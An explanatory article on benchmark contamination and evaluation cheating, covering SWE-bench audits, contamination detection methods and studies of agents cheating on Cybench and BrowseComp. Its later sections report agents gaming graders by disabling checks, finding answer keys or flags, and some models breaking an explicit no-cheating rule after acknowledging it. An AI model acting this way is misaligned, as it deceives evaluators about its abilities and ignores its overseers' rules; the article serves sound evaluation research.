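The best-known example is GSM1k (2024), for which Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K and kept them private. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new problems, in model families such as Mistral, but the revised version of the GSM1k paper gives a maximum of about 8%. In both versions, the leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

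GSM8K may have been in the leading models' training data even though their gap is small, because a model that can already solve a problem gains nothing from remembering the answer. Contamination raises scores most for models that could not otherwise solve the problems, so a leaked test tends to make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

Within a single test, developers can also compare results on items that appear in the training data with results on items that don't. Meta's developers used this method to estimate that contamination might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that contamination had very little effect overall. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that a 2024 study of two programming benchmarks found performance gaps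 of 32% to 62.5% between the items most and least similar to the training data. These comparisons are less convincing than results on newly written tests, because the problems that appear most often on the web may also be the easiest.

The newest matched comparison of coding agents starts from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers limited contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the projects concerned. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which slightly changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by demanding lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from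 83.8% to 68.0%.

The drops equal about 12 and 14 of the 89 tasks. Both models still solved most of the changed tasks, so most of their ability carried over. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because an added requirement can make a task harder even for an agent that has never seen the original. The drop could also come from tuning a model to this kind of task without training on the test items. The repeat included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show whether current leading models would have a small gap like the one found on GSM1k.

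### SWE-bench Verified

A capable system could have passed in most of these cases without a leak, but probably not on some items in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an earlier benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from public Python projects, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

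They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of one particular solution and rejected others that worked. One problem in the pylint project could be passed only by creating a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They checked for things that nobody had asked for. A problem from the sympy mathematics library described one fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
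- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI deliberately picked problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, and OpenAI considered those 82 extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the best model or person.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One came from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had a parameter of that name, added in about version 4.1 or 4.2. Django's release notes list it under 4.1.

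A programmer who understood the task could have written a working solution but named the parameter `no_new`, `allow_create` or something else, and the tests would have failed it. Nobody can work out which name the original programmer chose by reasoning about the code, so someone who doesn't remember it can only guess.

Passing such an item is therefore almost no evidence of skill. Suppose that, without remembering the solution, a skilled programmer would guess the name 2% of the time and an unskilled one would never pass, while anyone who remembers the full solution passes 90% of the time. If each has an even chance of remembering it, the skilled programmer passes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46 and the unskilled one with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. Failing the item is also weak evidence about skill.

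GPT-5.2 may have remembered only the name and still had to write code that worked. It could have learned the name from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark itself. Those notes count as a discussion of the item in the sense used in the table above, and a working Django developer might know them too. Such knowledge would be legitimate if the score were meant to show familiarity with Django, but most people read SWE-bench scores as evidence that a model can repair code it has not seen before.

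On a 500-item benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score improved over the previous six months. A few unfair items can therefore matter a great deal when the leading models are a point or two apart, though this doesn't prove that memory produced the improvement.

OpenAI also prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall the benchmark, and each reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The evidence for contamination is strong, but the post doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. As Ganhotra complains, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate a score on the sound tasks alone.

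### SWE-bench Pro and hidden rules

At the time, SWE-bench Pro looked cleaner. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but no model could recite a complete fix. Within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

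Those figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Excluding those, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks have overly strict tests, unstated requirements or misleading descriptions. A model that failed all of these could score at most 75% to 77%, so the best model must have passed enough of them to gain at least 3 to 5 points. Broken tasks aren't always impossible, and the model may have guessed well or picked up the project's conventions from nearby code. The other obvious explanation is that it remembered the answers from training.

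Developers have acknowledged that possibility. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted with the model's SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its checks had flagged some problems in both Pro and Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were also copying fixes from the projects' edit histories during the test.

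A case from November 2026 resembles the Django one. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of technical computer tasks, grades agents with tests they can't see. In one task the agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The task never states the ranges, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four when asked to list its instructions.

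Music textbooks give conventional ranges for these voices, so that example alone is weak evidence. A comparison with an earlier model provides stronger evidence. While working normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote out what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, against 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. An AI judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers may be off. In a test from an earlier report, Kimi-K3.1-Pro also kept following one of the hidden rules after the task was changed to contradict it.

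## How contamination is detected, and why it is hard to rule out

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced whole test files from memory, but most models show subtler signs of contamination. Researchers look for those signs in different ways depending on what they can access. A developer can search the training data, while an outsider may have access to the probabilities a model assigns to a text, or only to its answers.

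### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search for sequences of words that a test item and a training text share. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a collection of translated training texts, outlines a program that puts every test item into a standard format, indexes all its sequences of 8 to 13 words, and then removes any matching material from the training data.

The 19-word question about the baker's loaves contains seven 13-word sequences, and an exact copy would match all of them. But all seven include "£3 each and 12 at £4 each", so changing "and" to "plus" would leave no match. A search for 8-word sequences would still find the altered copy, but it would miss the version about a woman's stall, which shares no run of more than two words with the original.

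Word matching also produces false positives. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) gives an example of two different multiple-choice questions that match because their options follow the same pattern. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, point out that a reading test can match because its passages come from Wikipedia, even if its questions never leaked. High counts therefore need careful interpretation. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite such a count for GPT-3, for which OpenAI flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks.

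*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* measured how well developers' standard published filters remove training texts that pose the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. For CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, the best filter removed 6.5% of these texts. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all the filters together removed 0.57%.

To find the texts, the researchers used a model that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They looked for training texts whose numbers were close to a test item's, and an AI judge decided which ones posed the same problem. This search found a match for 76% of the CodeForces problems and every MBPP exercise, though it covered only 1% of the first-stage training data. Some of the matches are debatable. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that calculates the volume of a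 sphere, and its match is a function in the language C that attempts the same calculation but gives the wrong volume, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.

Developers can miss even exact copies of test questions. The same researchers found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data of the open model Olmo 3. Its developers had filtered their data, and they have since fixed the error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training pool. The paper's original script had checked the other sources but skipped the one containing these matches, because the researchers assumed they had used it only for testing.

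### Membership tests and the order test

Membership tests use a model's probabilities to judge whether a text was in its training data. One of them, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the words in the text to which the model assigned the lowest probability. A memorised text usually contains fewer very improbable words than an unfamiliar one, so its average tends to be higher. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), such tests work best when the text resembles the form that appeared in the training data.

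However, a model also assigns high probabilities to simple or formulaic text that it has never seen. Oren and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the same benchmark items in different orders. Benchmark makers usually publish their items in a file, often in an arbitrary order. When the order is arbitrary, a model should assign it a higher probability than other orders only if it has memorised the file and so learned which item follows which.

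Suppose a file contains three items. The table shows invented log-probabilities for each of their possible orders. A number closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Order of the items | Model that never saw the file | Model that memorised the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (published) | −90.2 | −71.0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −89.9 | −84.6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −90.5 | −86.1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −90.1 | −79.8 |
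| 3, 1, 2 | −90.3 | −80.2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −90.0 | −88.3 |

The published order is about average for the first model, but for the second it is 12.8 above the average of the other five orders. Every row contains the same items, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

Three items are too few to prove anything, because the published order would come top by chance one time in six. If a tester divided a longer file into ten groups of three, the probability of the published order coming top in every group by chance would be one in 6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. The full test, which doesn't require the published order to come top in every group, splits the file into around 50 groups. In each group, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. It then checks statistically whether the average difference across groups is above zero.

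Oren and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten test sets in its training data. The test detected all seven sets planted at least 10 times and none of the three planted once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They then tested four public models of the time on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. But they made about 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one result that small about 3% of the time.

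The order test needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which many companies do not offer. It also detects only verbatim copies in the published order, so it would miss a paraphrase or a shuffled file. It raises false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary. To check for this, Oren and colleagues ran the test on models that could not have seen the benchmarks, and excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files as a result.

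*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the open models it tried. Some of that contamination may be real, but one of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file lists those questions together, even an uncontaminated model may assign a higher probability to the published order, because repeated text is easy to predict.

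### Hidden options and reworded questions

A tester who sees only a model's answers can still look for signs that it memorized them. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) applied three methods to six models and MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

The researchers began by searching the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five search snippets contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The figure measures what is on the web, but the researchers could not tell which of those pages any model had trained on. They also estimated that contamination had raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by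 0.4, not by measuring a gain.

The next method tests whether a model knows text that it should not be able to work out. The researchers hid one of the wrong options in each question, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to supply the hidden option. In a separate probe, they hid a long word from the question. They flagged a question if the model restored the word exactly or produced at least half the words of the hidden option. On average, they flagged 72.5% of questions.

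That is a poor estimate of how much the models had memorised, because many of the gaps are easy to fill. Some MMLU questions ask whether two statements are true and offer all four combinations as options. If "False, False" is missing, it can be worked out from the other three. Language models also learn to do something close to predicting a missing word from its context in training, so it makes little sense to compare their success with picking a word at random from the dictionary. A fair comparison would be with their success on new questions in the same style.

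DeepSeek-R1's results look especially odd. It never restored an option or a word exactly, yet it produced half the words of the hidden option 76.6% of the time. It also answered only 29.2% of the original questions in the rewording test correctly, barely better than guessing. Reddy and Karmakar take this as a sign that it had memorised the ideas in MMLU without the wording. A simpler explanation is that the marking software misread R1's replies. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and a long reply can easily contain half the words of a short option without matching it exactly.

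For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions in two ways, once by paraphrasing them and once by describing the main people or things in them instead of naming them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the descriptive versions. These averages give a drop of 7.0 points from the originals to the descriptive versions, but the breakdown by subject implies a drop of 11.5 points from the same answers, so some of the published numbers must be wrong.

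Memorization could cause such a drop, but so could several other things. A question about "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation" requires the solver to identify Lincoln before answering, which makes it slightly harder than one that names him. The model that rewrites a question may change its meaning, so that the official answer is no longer correct. Models are also sensitive to the wording of questions they haven't memorized.

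In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive 13 models were to rewording, using paraphrases that had passed several checks. On some benchmarks, more than a fifth of a model's answers differed from its most common answer across all versions of the question. Many answers changed from wrong to right. A tester who rewords only the questions a model got right will therefore see its accuracy fall on them, even if rewording makes no difference on average.

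On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, all 13 models did 3 to 6 points worse on average when the paraphrases were included, which may be a sign that they remembered the original wording. But most of the drop disappeared when the researchers took each model's most common answer across all versions of a question. A model that could answer only by recognising the original would have failed on most of the paraphrases. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question, since human annotators agreed with 92% to 98% of those they checked, and this could account for part of a drop this small. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found a similar drop on science questions and attributed it to memory or brittleness without separating the two. Also rewording questions that the model cannot have seen would help separate them, because only the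 extra drop on the old questions would point to memory.

### Qwen and the random rewards

Another way to check whether a model has memorized a test is to give it the start of a test item and see whether it writes the rest. In 2025 this method helped explain a strange result in reinforcement learning. Researchers normally reward a model for correct answers, but one group rewarded Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty rewards (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that the model's score on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Some people concluded that models could learn to reason better with almost no guidance.

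Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model's training data included the test. They gave the model the first part of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. The table compares the model with Llama 3.1 8B, which gained little or nothing from random rewards.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 60% shown | Llama, 60% shown | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama, 80% shown |
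|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full question asks how many such integers n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, the related general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7.

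AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the 2025 contest took place after the release of Qwen2.5. When shown the first 60% of each problem, the model completed the text of a fifth of the 2024 problems but none of the 2025 ones, which is strong evidence that it had seen the older problems. When shown 80%, it also completed 5 of the 30 problems from 2025. The last few words of a problem are sometimes easy to guess, so a completion test needs unseen problems for comparison and should not show too much of each one.

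Wu and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards, and the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 improved, as before. Much of the gain disappeared when they compared its final score with its score before training, measured without the experiment's chat format, so the training had partly taught it to cope with that format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced unstable training and no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view.

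The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong, but it is less certain that this explains the results with random rewards. Long sums with decimal answers are a different task from competition problems, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers when training the model on the sums. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, based on how the training algorithm works. It adds that none of its own training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, though that does not rule out copies of the test problems elsewhere in Qwen's data.

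Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, present the best evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. They tested OLMo 2, whose training data are public, on newly generated word problems. One version began at 13.5% accuracy. Across 16 training runs that rewarded its own answers at random, it gained 13.7 points on average, and the best run reached 57%. In another experiment, the training prompts told the model to solve a maths problem but gave it random text instead of a problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. With the instruction removed too, no run scored above 23%.

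Those prompts contained no problem whose answer the model could have remembered. Mao and colleagues think that training with random rewards can bring out an ability that a model has but does not use consistently. The best runs show a larger effect than is typical, and this version of OLMo 2 had recently been trained on material aimed at such tasks, which may have included similar problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In any case, a higher MATH-500 score from a Qwen2.5 model is no longer good evidence of better reasoning. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to use clean benchmarks and test several families of models.

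### Why a negative result proves little

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a whole test leaked. A high score can then multiply the odds that the model has the ability by at most 5. She runs a detection method that flags 60% of leaked tests and 5% of clean ones, and it does not flag this one. The chance of a leak falls to about 9.5%, and the limit rises from 5 to about 10.5. If the method flags only 10% of leaked tests, the chance of a leak falls only to about 19%.

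For most commercial models, outside evaluators do not know the error rates of a membership test. The test produces a score, and they have to decide how high it must be to count as contamination. To set that threshold properly, they need a list of texts the model trained on and a list of texts it did not, matched in difficulty and style. Outsiders rarely have these lists. If they borrow a threshold from another model, or choose one that seems reasonable, they cannot tell how many leaks the test would miss.

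Later training can also remove the signs of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on models contaminated for the study. Several methods worked fairly well at first. After the models went through reinforcement learning, these methods became less accurate, in some cases little better than guessing, yet the models kept most of the score gain from the leak. A clean result is therefore especially weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated if it has had a lot of reinforcement learning.

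Developers could settle many cases by searching their own training data, but most do not publish it, so nobody else can repeat the search. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, nearly all the checks they have disclosed use some form of word matching. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes one such filter and notes that it cannot rule out paraphrased leaks.

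### Why a positive result does not show an inflated score

Finding a test item in the training data shows that the model could have learned the answer, but the model may have since forgotten the item or been able to solve it anyway. The leaked text may also have contained the question without the answer. The order test cannot distinguish these cases, because a model can learn the order of the questions from a file that has no answers.

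Olmo 3's training data contained exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic benchmark, yet the model solved only about 37% of its puzzles. When researchers trained the model further on worked solutions to half of the puzzles, its accuracy on that half rose by 11.5 points, so the earlier exposure had evidently not taught it all the answers.

The same leak can also affect models very differently. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* removed the leaked logic questions, the scores of the model versions it compared changed by 0.7 to 22.2 points. These changes do not measure score inflation exactly, because the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the remaining ones.

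## Answers found during the test

Search-time leakage happens when a system with tools finds the published answer or solution during the test. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the answer to have been in the model's training data, so it can affect a benchmark written after the model's release, once the answers are online.

Search-time leakage is also easier to trace than memorisation, because nobody can read a memorised answer off a model's parameters, but an agent's transcript usually lists its searches and the pages it opened. An evaluator can identify the page that held the answer, block it and run the item again. This requires the full transcript, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that commercial research agents provide only a summary and a list of links.

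Agents can also find answers in places other than the web. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, once discovered that its agents had found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

### Finding an answer and benefiting from it

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. On about 3.4% of the questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on the whole exam by about half a percentage point.

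Blocking the source of leaked answers gives better evidence of their effect than comparing affected questions with unaffected ones, which may differ in difficulty. On the science benchmark GPQA, agents with access to Hugging Face did no better on the affected questions than on the rest. But when the researchers blocked the site, one agent did worse on the affected questions.

An agent can find many leaked answers without scoring much higher. Wang's team gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks probably added very little.

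The same researchers report that leakage can inflate scores on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That figure appears to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may be because the 77 questions were harder.

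### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a test of search skill, using a multi-agent set-up in which one copy of the model directs others that do the searching. According to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model took its answer from benchmark materials on 11 questions (0.87%). On nine of these, it came across leaked answers. On the other two, it worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and recovered the answer key.

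Anthropic had not restricted where the model could search. In one case, the model had processed about 30 million tokens in twelve languages, and hundreds of its searches had failed. It began to treat the question as a possible benchmark item because it was so oddly specific. The model recovered two answers by looking for the benchmark. It checked one with an ordinary web search and submitted the other directly. It tried the same approach on 16 more problems without success. Looking for the benchmark can also lower a score, because in four cases the model stopped looking for the answer itself and never gave a usable one.

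Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model originally reported a multi-agent score of 86.81%. After an improved check flagged the 11 problems, Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score fell to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to 85.94% and overstated the effect of the leaks.

In the separate single-agent run, the check flagged three problems. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent score also fell by the equivalent of three problems, but that correction counts problems the model failed once the leaks were gone, while the single-agent correction assumes the model would have failed all three.

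Anthropic flagged another set of 11 multi-agent problems for a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five stayed correct when it reran them. Eight out of 11 is therefore not a general rate. These are single attempts at a few problems, so luck could explain much of the difference.

### CAISI's review of its own tests

In November 2025 CAISI published the results of a search through its old transcripts. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators have implemented it. They distinguish two kinds. The first is solution contamination, in which the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution. Here the term refers to leaks during the test, not in the training data. The second is grader gaming, in which the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring to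 get a high mark without doing the intended task.

A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Background* to the review explains that, for a measurement, it matters whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not whether the model knew it did. That is the right standard for deciding what a score shows, but not whether a model is trustworthy.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI models reviewed each transcript alongside the intended solution and rated from 1 to 10 how confident they were that the agent had cheated. The paper reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case where cheating had apparently succeeded.

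| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of logs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read later versions of the code they had to repair | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that suited only the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed a server without using the intended vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

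These figures are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. All the grader gaming that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which did it on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has since reported finding cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*).

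### Three estimates for Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. The solver has to exploit a deliberately vulnerable program, or analyse files, to obtain a secret string called the flag. After a competition, people often publish solutions, and some include the flag.

Researchers have published three very different estimates of how often agents cheat on the benchmark. CAISI's estimate is 0.3%, and an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues in April 2026 put the figure at 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the AI security company Dreadnode, reported 37.1% across 22 models on 23 of the tasks.

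| | CAISI | April 2026 audit | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.3% | 3.4% | 37.1% |
| Share of what | All runs | Successful runs (16 of 464) | Successful runs (78 of 210) |
| What counted | The agent succeeded by using an online solution | The agent succeeded by using a write-up or overwriting tests | The agent succeeded and had tried to find the solution or flag improperly |
| Models found cheating | 2 | 4 | 21 of 22 |

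Different denominators explain a small part of the spread. CAISI divided by all runs, including failures. On that basis, Dreadnode's figure would be 15% (78 cheated passes in 506 runs), still about fifty times CAISI's.

Dreadnode also defined cheating more broadly than CAISI, which counted only runs in which the online solution led to the success. Dreadnode counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for a write-up of the challenge before obtaining the flag, even if the search returned nothing. The 78 passes therefore include an unknown number in which the agent solved the task by itself.

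CAISI's logs also came from older models, of which only GPT-5 (three cases) and o3 (one case) used online solutions successfully. At least one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, appears in both studies, and neither found it cheating on Cybench in this way. This suggests the choice of models matters, although R1 also passed none of Dreadnode's tasks when it had no instructions about cheating.

Dreadnode made searching easier than CAISI did by giving its agents tools designed for searching the web and reading pages. CAISI's agents reached the internet through general coding tools. Of the 167 runs in which Dreadnode's agents cheated or tried to, 161 involved web searches.

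Task selection probably raised Dreadnode's figure as well. CAISI used all 40 tasks, while Dreadnode chose 23 of medium difficulty, on which agents often got stuck. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, spent more than 200 messages on one challenge before looking for a write-up, which contained the trick it had missed. Five tasks account for 40 of the 78 cheated passes.

The audits may also have differed in how much cheating they caught. Dreadnode found that its AI judge missed signs of cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so it added a program that searched for telltale words, such as the names of competitions, and had a person settle the remaining disagreements. Nobody has run the same audit on all three sets of transcripts, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

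Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have suppressed some cheating. That does not seem to explain CAISI's low figure, since its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench instructions had not told models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

### Telling agents not to cheat

With no instructions about cheating, Dreadnode's models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. Excluding every pass with a sign of cheating reduced this to 26.1%. Further runs suggest that cheating added less to the average than this 15-point difference.

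The researchers reran the tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately and not to search for the solution. In a third set of runs, they listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with cheating or an attempt | All passes | Passes with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
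| Cheating means failure | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The middle row excludes one model, Grok 4.20, which gave up on most tasks without trying them. The other rows include it, but excluding it would change each of their figures by less than two points.

Models that had looked for solutions could evidently solve many of the tasks without them, as Opus 4.6 could with most of the flagged BrowseComp problems. If the clean passes under either instruction fairly measure what the models could do unaided, cheating added about 6 or 7 points to the original score, not 15.

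That estimate is rough, because the instructions may have changed more than cheating. On the five tasks where models had originally cheated least, clean passes rose from 62 to 72 under the strictest instruction, though only 7 of the original 110 runs had involved cheating. The instruction may have made models more persistent, or the rise may be due to chance. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer for a single model.

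Excluding cheated passes can badly underrate a model that looks up answers it could have found on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 originally passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but only 8 cleanly, which placed it below the weaker Sonnet 4.6, with 10 clean passes. When told to solve the tasks legitimately, Opus 4.8 passed 20 without any sign of cheating, more than any other model. Under the strictest instruction it passed 14, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's original score as inflated fivefold because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean, but it had 9 and 7 clean passes in the later runs.

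On other tasks, looking up the solution did replace solving the problem. Models originally passed three of the cryptography tasks a total of 20 times, and every pass involved cheating. In 129 further attempts under the two instructions, they passed only once without cheating. An average over all 23 tasks combines these cases with ones in which the model could have solved the task without the write-up.

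Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strictest instruction. The number of runs in which agents searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which they looked for the flag in their own test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, a model referred to the rule and then broke it. An evaluator who needs to rule out lookups therefore has to block them, though adding an instruction as well takes little effort.

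### When looking things up is the skill

Programmers and security researchers routinely look things up, so a test that prohibits it may not measure what they do. CAISI judges a lookup by whether the information would be available in the situation the test imitates. A programmer fixing a bug today can read the documentation, but not the fix a colleague will write next month. CAISI also considers it legitimate to install software packages or, in cryptography challenges, to consult a public database of factorised numbers.

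Whether a search is acceptable can depend on what the score is meant to show. Real attackers can look up published instructions for exploiting a well-known software fault, so finding them is part of the ability being tested if the score is meant to show what an agent could do to systems with known faults. But if the score is meant to show that the agent can work out how to exploit a fault for itself, finding the instructions lets it succeed without doing so.

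Dreadnode allowed searches for general techniques but not for a particular challenge, and the distinction can be fine. One task requires two different inputs that a program treats as identical, and two cryptographers had already published such a pair. Under the strictest instruction, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up of the challenge and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later it read a write-up anyway and used the pair. If it had found the cryptographers' own work by searching for the technique, Dreadnode would have counted the pass as clean. The agent would have used the same pair, but it would have had to recognise which research applied to the problem, which is a large part of the skill.

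Blocking the internet prevents most search-time leakage but also removes legitimate help. CAISI has decided to run its coding tests entirely offline, but to allow package installation and a list of approved sites in its security tests. An offline score may underestimate what an agent could do with ordinary access to documentation.

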